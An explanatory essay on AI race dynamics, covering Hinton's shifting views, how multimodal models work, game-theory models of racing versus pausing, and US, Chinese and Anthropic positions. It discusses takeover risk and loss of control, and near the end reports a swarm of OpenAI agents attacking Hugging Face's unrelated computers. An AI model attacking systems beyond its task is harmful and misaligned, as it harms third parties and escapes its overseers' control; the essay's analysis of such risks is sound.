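# Will AI progress slow under international competition, and are large multimodal models the right path?

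## The two claims and what they mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly in the 2020s, mostly through large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (weights) learned from data rather than set by a programmer. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable of these networks, called frontier models. Two claims about the future of AI come up repeatedly. The competition claim is that rivalry between countries will keep AI progress from slowing. The multimodal claim is that large multimodal models, which are large neural networks trained on several kinds of data such as text, images, audio and video, are the right way to build more capable systems.

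The best-known person to make both claims is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about their dangers. He made both in *Rethinking AI’s power and limits*, an interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana. The interview dates from about May 2024, because Hinton was on the programme of Sana's Stockholm summit on 15 May, and Sana quotes a remark he made there about GPT-4 that also appears in the interview. When Hellermark asked about slowing the field down, Hinton saw "not much chance that the field will slow down, partly because it's international". Hellermark later asked whether researchers had put all their eggs in one basket, and Hinton called training big models on multimodal data "such a promising approach that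 we should go pretty much all in on it". He was answering separate questions and did not offer either answer as a reason for the other, and one can accept either claim while rejecting the other.

Hinton's claim about competition is a forecast, not advice. In 2023, according to MIT Sloan, he thought that stopping AI development might be rational but was unlikely to happen, partly because companies and countries compete. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, reported a talk of 9 February 2024 in which he emphasised profit as the obstacle. He did not much want a slowdown then either. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* records him saying in the same talk that the main point was to work out how to make the systems benevolent. His advice has since changed. By September 2026 he supported a slowdown, according to Wood (2026) in *Godfather of AI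 joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. In November, 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview on the American programme *Firing Line*, quoted him urging ordinary readers to demand regulation. He may well still hold the forecast, since he told NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that the companies claim to want regulation and then object to any particular rule.

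### Three ways progress could slow

Whether competition can prevent a slowdown depends on what would cause one.

People might choose to slow AI progress. A company can hold back a training run, a government can cap what companies may build, and two governments can agree on limits. Deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development, is now called pacing.

Progress might also slow because the inputs stop growing. Hinton told Valence that neural networks succeeded "mainly" because of scale, by which he meant many connections, a lot of training data and a huge amount of computation. That scale requires chips, electricity, usable data and investors' money, any of which can run short. A shortage might not affect everyone equally, because the inputs are unevenly distributed. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the United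 States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent.

Progress could also slow because each unit of input yields less. Even with enough chips and money, doubling computation might bring only a small improvement where it used to bring a large one.

These causes of slower progress are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a company doubles its computation every six months and each doubling adds 5 points to its models' score on some test, for a gain of 10 points a year. The gain would fall to 5 points a year if the company agreed with its rivals to double only once a year, if it could get only enough chips to double once a year, or if it kept doubling every six months but each doubling added only 2.5 points. A chart of scores by year would look the same in all three cases.

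Competition affects these causes very differently. It weakens the will to hold back and frees up money for chips and power stations. It does little to change what a doubling of inputs yields, except by paying more people to look for better methods. The causes also affect one another. Poor yields can scare off investors, and then inputs stop growing too, while a government that wants a slowdown may get it by restricting chips. According to NDTV, the investor Michael Burry has suggested that development has already slowed on its own and that the AI company heads who call for pacing want an excuse to hide it. To judge whether he is right, one would need to know both the models' scores and what the companies were spending to get them.

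### Four meanings of "the right path"

The destination is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each survey of experts defines it differently. People who argue over whether large multimodal models lead there may be defending any of these positions:

- Scaling alone suffices. The same kind of model, with more data and more computation, will get there.
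- Scaling suffices with additions, such as reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and its weights shift towards the attempts that score well), tools such as a search engine, and lasting memory.
- These models are one necessary part of a system that also needs something of a different kind.
- They are a dead end, and the effort should go elsewhere.

Hinton's views in the Sana interview fit best with scaling plus additions. He thought reinforcement learning might well be a missing component, though not an entirely necessary one. He was firmer about what he calls fast weights, which are temporary changes that a brain makes to its connections and uses as short-term memory. Today's networks change their activity from moment to moment, but their weights change only slowly, during training. His "all in" answer is a weaker claim than any of the four, because it was about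 where most researchers should spend their time. Someone can back an approach heavily because it is working without believing that it will be enough. He added that it was good to have some people trying apparently crazy things.

Other writers are harder to place than their tone suggests. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* that text-only models lack grounding in the senses and that the quest for AGI requires moving beyond them. Their argument makes multimodal training necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic, holds in Hinton's paraphrase that minds work by symbols and rules and that current models understand nothing. Someone could believe that and still use such a model as one component among several.

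Two researchers can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions, as Hinton and his student Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, once did. Sutskever kept saying that a bigger network would work better. Hinton thought this was a cop-out because new ideas would be needed too. Sutskever was claiming that size improves a model, and Hinton was denying that size is enough, so both could be right. Looking back, Hinton says that Sutskever was basically right, and that new ideas like the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current models) also helped a lot.

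Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as an addition. Fast weights might require different hardware, even though they sound like a modest addition. Current training is efficient because the hardware runs many examples through the same weights at once, and Hinton points out that this stops working if every example temporarily changes the weights. A critic could therefore fairly call a network with fast weights a different kind of system.

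### How a large multimodal model works

Every input to the network first becomes a list of vectors, which are rows of numbers. A program splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and looks up a vector for each. An image is usually cut into small squares called patches. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 784 patches, and a layer of the network turns the colour values of each patch into one vector. Sound is split into segments of time. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes a system that takes video frames in consecutive pairs, duplicates a still image to make a pair, and has a separate tokenizer for audio. After this step, all the vectors have the same length and one network processes them in the same way. The reason for sharing a network is that a bark on a recording and a dog running through a video both involve the concept "dog", and a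 shared network needs to learn that concept only once.

Some designs go further and replace each piece of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes, turning the image into a string of symbols much like text. This loses detail, and An and colleagues find that the leading models mostly keep the continuous vectors.

The vectors then pass through a transformer. Each layer computes how relevant every vector is to every other and mixes information between them accordingly, a process called attention. This lets the vector for the word "it" take in information from the patches that show the dog. Designs differ in how early they mix image and text information. In late fusion, a separately trained image network processes the image and passes a summary to a language model. In mid-fusion, separate encoders process each kind of data and feed their results into the inner layers of a joint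 network. In early fusion, patches and words share one network from the start, without separate encoders. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, as examples of early fusion.

An and colleagues consider early fusion ideal, but they report that most models that interpret images still rely on a dedicated vision encoder. Their comparison covers only models with a public architecture, which excludes the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of the models they compare are multimodal only in their input. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes in text, images and video but produces only text.

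Pretraining comes next, the stage in which the model learns to predict missing or following parts of a very large body of data. Suppose the patches of a photograph are followed by the words "The dog is", and the next word in the data is "barking". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave "barking", so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, and 0.8 gives about 0.2. An algorithm called backpropagation works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and training adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. The process repeats with each new example. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) used 250 billion tokens of text for pretraining and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data, which consisted of captioned images and documents that mix pictures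 and prose.

A multimodal model's training task matters a good deal. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a set-up in which only errors on text tokens count, so the network learns from a picture whatever helps it predict words. This is the version Hinton had in mind when he said "even if it's only to predict the next word". *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) adds a second task, restoring images from noise (a method known as diffusion), so the network can produce pictures as well as interpret them. An objection to models that only predict words may not apply to this second kind.

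A pretrained model continues whatever input it is given, and post-training covers the later stages that shape it to do the tasks users ask for. It typically starts with worked examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a mathematics problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, though more computation in pretraining also still helps. Today's frontier models therefore already combine scaling with additions, and few people who now speak of "scaling" mean pretraining alone.

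### Compute and the measures of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. A model that applied 10 billion weights to each of the 325 billion tokens above would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the trained model, roughly two per weight for each token. If the same model reasoned for 10,000 tokens before it answered, that would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a hundred million such answers would use as much compute as the whole training run. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size,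 data or compute grows.

Compute is a measure of input, and two measures of output are in wide use. One is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half the time on two-hour tasks, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace a person for two hours. The tasks are mostly software work, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a model handles images or sound.

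The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score per model. It uses the models' benchmark results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so an old model can be compared with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not "twice" one at 75. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon accounts for cost, so spending can rise steeply even when either measure rises steadily.

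### Where the two claims meet

Competition can supply inputs such as computing power. In Fortune (2026), Hinton described the temptation for anyone with stock options to "just build a huge computer and get on with it". He was speaking of companies, but a government that fears a rival has much the same temptation, and more money. How much progress the computer produces depends on the approach. If large multimodal models stopped improving with scale and nobody found anything better, progress would slow however hard countries competed.

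So the competition claim is true only if some approach keeps producing progress, whether that is large multimodal models or something else. The multimodal claim doesn't depend on competition, because a good method would still be good if every country agreed to use it slowly.

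## The case that competition between countries will prevent a slowdown

People who expect competition to prevent a slowdown argue that no country will deliberately hold back its AI developers while a rival continues.

### Hinton's argument and how it has changed

Hinton made the argument in May 2023, days after he announced that he was leaving Google. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him calling AI's development "just inevitable" under capitalism, or wherever countries like the United States and China compete. He gave a corporate example, saying that nobody can stop Google competing with Microsoft, and he didn't think Google had done anything wrong. According to Fortune (2023), he reasoned similarly that somebody else would have done his own work if he hadn't.

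His second reason was that AI is useful, for example in medicine. In a question-and-answer session with METR, he compared it with the atom bomb, saying that the bomb had few good uses and AI has a great many. If usefulness were the only obstacle to a slowdown, a government could slow its own industry and accept losing some growth and some medicines. If it has a rival, it also has to worry about what the rival will do with the advantage.

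In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. Hinton did not sign, explaining in his February 2024 talk, as IT World Canada reported, that a slowdown missed the main point and was not feasible. His evidence was OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Hinton argued that the company's set-up was slanted entirely towards safety "and profits still won". The episode is decent evidence about the influence of profit but weak evidence about competition between countries, since China had no part in it.

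By September 2026 Hinton was calling for a slowdown, which he had earlier called infeasible. He told ABC Radio in Australia that it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them, as Wood reported. On 16 September he addressed a briefing for senators led by Bernie Sanders, according to WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), relaying NBC News, reports that he gave Congress "maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down".

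So he has dropped one of his two claims from 2024, that speed is beside the point. He may still hold the other, that a slowdown is infeasible, because people often urge things they don't expect to happen. He told the podcast One Decision, in the episode *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, that he saw no chance of anyone stopping AI development, but someone can believe that and still hope to slow it.

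He has at least described how the politics might shift. In a Guardian interview, which Mediafax relayed in *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he predicted an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2027. He thought something like an attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week might be enough to make people pay attention. He also accused Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk of understanding the risks and preferring the money. If he is right, the companies won't slow down voluntarily, and pressure has to come from voters and governments.

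### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Hinton's argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. A country that races while the other slows gets 10, because it alone ends up with the most powerful technology. If both slow, each gets 6, because they share the benefits and have time to make the systems safe. If both race, each gets 4. A country that slows while the other races gets 1, because its rival overtakes it. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends only on their order. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff.

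| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Country A doesn't know what B will do, so it considers both cases. If B slows, A gets 10 points by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better by 4 points in the first case and by 3 in the second, so A races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 points each, although each would have gotten 6 if both had slowed.

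Trusting B to slow does not give A a reason to slow too. Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *q*. Racing is then worth 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) to A on average, and slowing is worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*). The difference is 3 + *q*, so racing is better for A whatever *q* is, and its advantage grows as A becomes more confident that B will slow.

Companies face the same incentives as countries, which is why Hinton can apply the same argument to Google and Microsoft as to the United States and China. But a government can order every company in its territory to slow down and fine the ones that don't, which removes the reward for racing alone. No authority can do this to the United States and China. Competition between companies is therefore a weaker obstacle to a slowdown than competition between countries, at least where a government is willing to act.

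Hinton makes an exception for the risk of an AI takeover, which would be bad for everyone. "We're all in the same boat", he said in 2023. He thinks rivals ought to be able to cooperate on preventing a takeover, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on avoiding nuclear war.

To see how far this exception could reach, suppose that if either country races, AI escapes control with probability *p* and both countries get 0. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the 6 a country gets when both slow if *p* is above 0.4. Above that level, a country that expects its rival to slow does best by slowing too. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because the danger is there either way and racing is worth 4(1 − *p*), compared with 1(1 − *p*) for slowing. A high enough risk of takeover therefore turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, in which assurances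 have a value they lacked before.

How governments behave depends on what they believe *p* to be. According to Wood, Hinton told ABC Radio that nobody knows what figure to give, and that the honest range runs from well above 1 percent to well below 99. Two governments could read the same evidence, put *p* on opposite sides of 0.4, and disagree about which game they are in.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

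The best-known formal model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

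A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its choice alone, every team chooses the safety level *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a limit of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With *μ* = 1, two teams and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With four teams, it is 75 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The number of teams matters because a team's own risk-taking can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With more teams, each is less likely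 to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

What the teams know about each other also matters. To the authors' surprise, disaster is least likely in this model when the teams know nothing, because they cannot see when the race is close. If all capabilities are public and the leading team is ahead by *d*, it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, again up to 1, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when the teams know nothing.

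The paper does not show that a race must be fast, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. In its model, capabilities are fixed at the start, and the scores determine who finishes first but not when. A race with a high chance of disaster could take two years or forty. The model also leaves out money, chips and researchers, on which speed depends. It does support the claim that a race is dangerous, because rivals will take fewer precautions if precautions slow them down.

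Some of what Hinton now says about competition also concerns danger rather than speed. At a Sana summit in New York in May 2026, he compared the AI industry to human evolution. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his view that competition between warring bands made people loyal to their own group and nasty to others. He expected that companies racing to build the smartest possible AI would produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

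### American officials

Donald Trump is the most prominent person in government to hold the competition view. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the industry pace itself, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins everything (Exame, 2026). He then told Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that the United States must beat China, and called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. On 26 September, after talks with Xi Jinping in Washington, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His reason was that America leads China by a lot and will keep it that way, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

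Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted AI companies held accountable for what they make, but also thought it important to stay ahead. Both remarks come from Reuters reports relayed by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In July 2025, David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, was one of three officials who signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*. It contains similar reasoning, describing a race for global dominance and predicting that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes support from both parties, at a congressional hearing in June, for keeping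 the lead.

Johnson and Trump give different reasons. Johnson fears being overtaken, which is the difference between 4 and 1 in the table. Trump mostly wants the prize, which is the difference between 10 and 6. If China could prove that it had slowed down, that would remove most of Johnson's reason but not most of Trump's. Trump also thinks the danger of a takeover is a hoax, so his *p* is close to zero and Hinton's exception gives him no reason to hold back.

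Even Amodei accepts part of the argument. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reported that he told CNN the wrong people will end up in charge of the technology if "we" go too slow. According to Global Times, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

An official may cite China because it is a convenient argument against regulation he would oppose anyway. Johnson's confidence that companies can regulate themselves has no obvious connection with China. We can't tell from public statements how much officials would still resist regulation without competition from China.

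### How Chinese researchers answered

Several Chinese engineers reacted badly to the American calls to slow down, in posts that Exame collected. Zhang Xuanming, who works on the Qwen models at the technology company Alibaba, wrote that people with resources can withstand a pause but people still making their way cannot. He argued that a slowdown is a precaution for the leaders but threatens to close the frontier to those catching up before they can compete. Lin Junyang, formerly the lead researcher on Qwen, complained of being told to slow down just as the Chinese were trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and then change the rules.

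Their objection differs from the fear of cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, and in one respect it is harder to meet. The table gives each country 6 if both slow down. Suppose instead that a slowdown freezes the ranking, so that it is worth 8 to the leader and only 3 to the follower. The follower gets 4 from a race, so it would reject the deal even if the leader were guaranteed to comply. To accept, it would need compensation, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits.

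In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). He expected these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Chinese state media have their own reasons to say this, but anyone who read the essay could also have suspected that the proposal was self-serving.

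Other Chinese commentators doubted that the Americans meant it. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told Global Times that no company will slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." He was describing the payoff of 10 for racing alone. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same American companies were still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to go public.

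Chinese companies and officials also showed little interest in slowing. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the American government to help pace the industry, but Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign of such interest in Beijing. In September the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion). According to Exame, 60 percent of the money was for the next version of its GLM model and for a system that could train itself entirely. That week Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main arena of rivalry between superpowers.

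Senior Chinese figures were still rejecting a slowdown in December, at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also quotes Gong Ke, the head of a government-linked AI strategy institute, who wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Neither man gave fear of the United States as his reason. Gao's position would make sense even without rivals, because China wants the growth. This is Hinton's second reason, usefulness, so China's refusal to slow is only partial evidence that competition is the cause.

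Opinion in China is also less uniform than the September posts suggest. In 2023 several Chinese experts backed the open letter that Hinton declined to sign. One of them told the South China Morning Post, in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, that he didn't agree with everything in the letter but hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. On 14 September 2026, while state media were attacking Amodei, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warned of one of his main worries, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Gao was also prepared to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. Chinese officials and advisers share some of the fears behind the call to slow down, but they reject a slowdown and distrust the people who proposed it.

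### What has to be true for the argument to work

Racing is the better choice in both columns of the table only if the table is right to value it higher in each, at 10 versus 6 and 4 versus 1. Each of those rankings depends on an assumption about the world.

The first is that being first brings a large prize. If a country got 5 instead of 10 from racing alone, it would rather slow down when its rival did. The prize would be that small if followers could copy each advance within months, or if most of the benefit came from using AI widely rather than owning the best model. Trump's remark that the winner wins everything implies the opposite. In an analysis that Global Times quotes, the investment bank JPMorgan judged that recent Chinese models came close to the American frontier while being free to download and much cheaper to run. If that continues, being first may be worth less than either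 government supposes.

The argument also assumes that the rival can continue alone. The payoff of 1 is for being overtaken, but a rival that depends on the leader for chips, or for model outputs to train on, slows when the leader slows and so can't overtake it. Open release reduces this dependence, since anyone can continue developing a model whose weights are public. Hinton said in 2024 that the most important regulation would be a ban on open-sourcing big models. He was worried about criminals and other bad actors, but the ban would also make it harder for a rival country to continue alone.

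The last assumption is that neither country can verify the other's restraint. With good verification, each could promise to slow for as long as the other did. Racing alone would then last only until the other side noticed, so the countries would in effect be choosing between 6 each and 4 each. The obstacle to verification is partly political. Trump said after the summit that a country in the lead doesn't open up its AI to the other side. It is also partly technical, and that part would remain even if the governments trusted each other. At the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan, head of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

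## The case that rival countries can slow down

People who think rivals can slow down mostly accept the logic of the prisoner's dilemma but dispute its payoffs. If racing might cause a disaster that harms everyone, a country that races also endangers itself.

### The payoffs when racing can end in disaster

An AI takeover scored 0 in the earlier calculation, only one point worse than being overtaken by a rival. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, would be far worse. Suppose instead that a disaster subtracts 100 points from each country's ordinary payoff. The risk of disaster is zero if both countries slow down, 5 percent if one races, and 7 percent if both race. Each country's expected loss from disaster is then 5 points if one races and 7 points if both do.

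| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | −4, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 10 − 5 = 5 by racing, so it slows. If B races, A gets 1 − 5 = −4 by slowing and 4 − 7 = −3 by racing, so it races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A hunter who doubts that the other will help is better off catching a hare alone.

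If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) to A and racing is worth 5*q* − 3(1 − *q*). Slowing is better whenever *q* is above one half, whereas in the original dilemma it was not better at any value of *q*.

If the risk when both race is 9 percent instead of 7, joining a race is worth 4 − 9 = −5, while staying out is still worth −4. Slowing is then A's best choice whatever B does, so the countries need neither trust nor a treaty to slow down.

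Ignoring the risk of disaster, racing leaves A 4 points better off than slowing if the other country slows, and 3 points better off if the other country races. A disaster would lose A 100 points. If the other country slows, A should therefore slow too when a single racer creates a risk above 4 percent. If the other country is already racing, A should stay out only when joining would add more than 3 percentage points to the risk. How much joining adds depends on how disasters happen. If each country's programme independently carries a 5 percent risk, two programmes carry a combined risk of 9.75 percent, so joining adds 4.75 percentage points and staying out is better. If only the first powerful system matters, a second racer adds danger mainly by making the first cut corners, which might add very little.

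### When a pause is in a state's own interest

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. They argued that the race to build it is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues summarise the argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They write that a race maximises the danger of great-power war and of losing control of AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. That conclusion is too strong, because in a stag hunt a rational country will race if it expects its rival to race.

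Roussel and colleagues built their own model to find out how bad a catastrophe must be for a state to benefit from pausing. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its AI is safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can be greater than 1.

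If two states are equally capable, *W* = 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that a state racing against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a pausing state wins only 18 percent of the time, and pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9.

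If the harm of a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe victory, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt (Trust). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, so trust no longer matters. Anyone who takes extinction seriously might accept a ratio that high, but it is much less obvious for a disaster the world could recover from.

These cutoffs fall if winning matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at *W* = 0.7. They also fall if the technology is more uncertain, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. Doubling the model's uncertainty while keeping *W* at 1 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

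When one state is ahead of the other, the leader may pause while the follower races, an outcome called Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

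The model shows that a pause can be rational under some conditions, but it doesn't show that the United States and China meet them. The paper lists several simplifications: both states put the same value on *C*, neither can choose careful development as a middle course, and the game ends when one of them builds superintelligence, although the loser might go on to build its own. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

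### Responding to a rival, and the problem of hidden progress

Countries can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm that races. A firm can instead pace itself, advancing no faster than safety allows. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

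Suppose, for example, that racing instead of pacing makes a firm's profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster and its rival's grow 20 points slower. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow only 10 points faster than if both had paced.

- If racing carries a risk of disaster below about 10 percent a year, the firms race, because even a mutual race is worth the danger.
- Between about 10 and 30 percent, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms prefer to pace, but a firm whose rival is certain to race would give up 30 points of growth by slowing, which is more than the safety is worth to it.
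- Above about 30 percent, a mutual race is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can enforce restraint. Each firm holds back as long as the other does, and races forever if the other cheats. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

Pacing is harder to sustain if cheating takes a long time to discover. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only what a company could do months ago. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead during that delay and keeps it after its rival responds. With the growth figures above, a risk of 12 percent a year would support pacing only if the delay were under about 3 months, while a risk of 20 percent would support it with a delay of up to about 19 months. These two results also assume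 that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm and that firms discount future profits at 50 percent a year. Pacing fails at risks below 10 percent even if cheating is discovered immediately, and it holds at risks above 30 percent however long discovery takes.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, whereas a government that also considered deaths would have more reason to slow down. But they also assume that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the firms do. If researchers can learn how to control advanced systems only by building them, slower development would also slow safety research, and slowing down would be less useful.

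### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei objected to earlier calls for a slowdown on roughly those grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks spending an extra year or two on making AI systems do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk.

Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose computers had nothing to do with their task. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his version of pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that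 they had.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts from organisations such as METR who would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They would inspect the training process as well as the finished models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could shorten the delay before a rival sees what a company can do.

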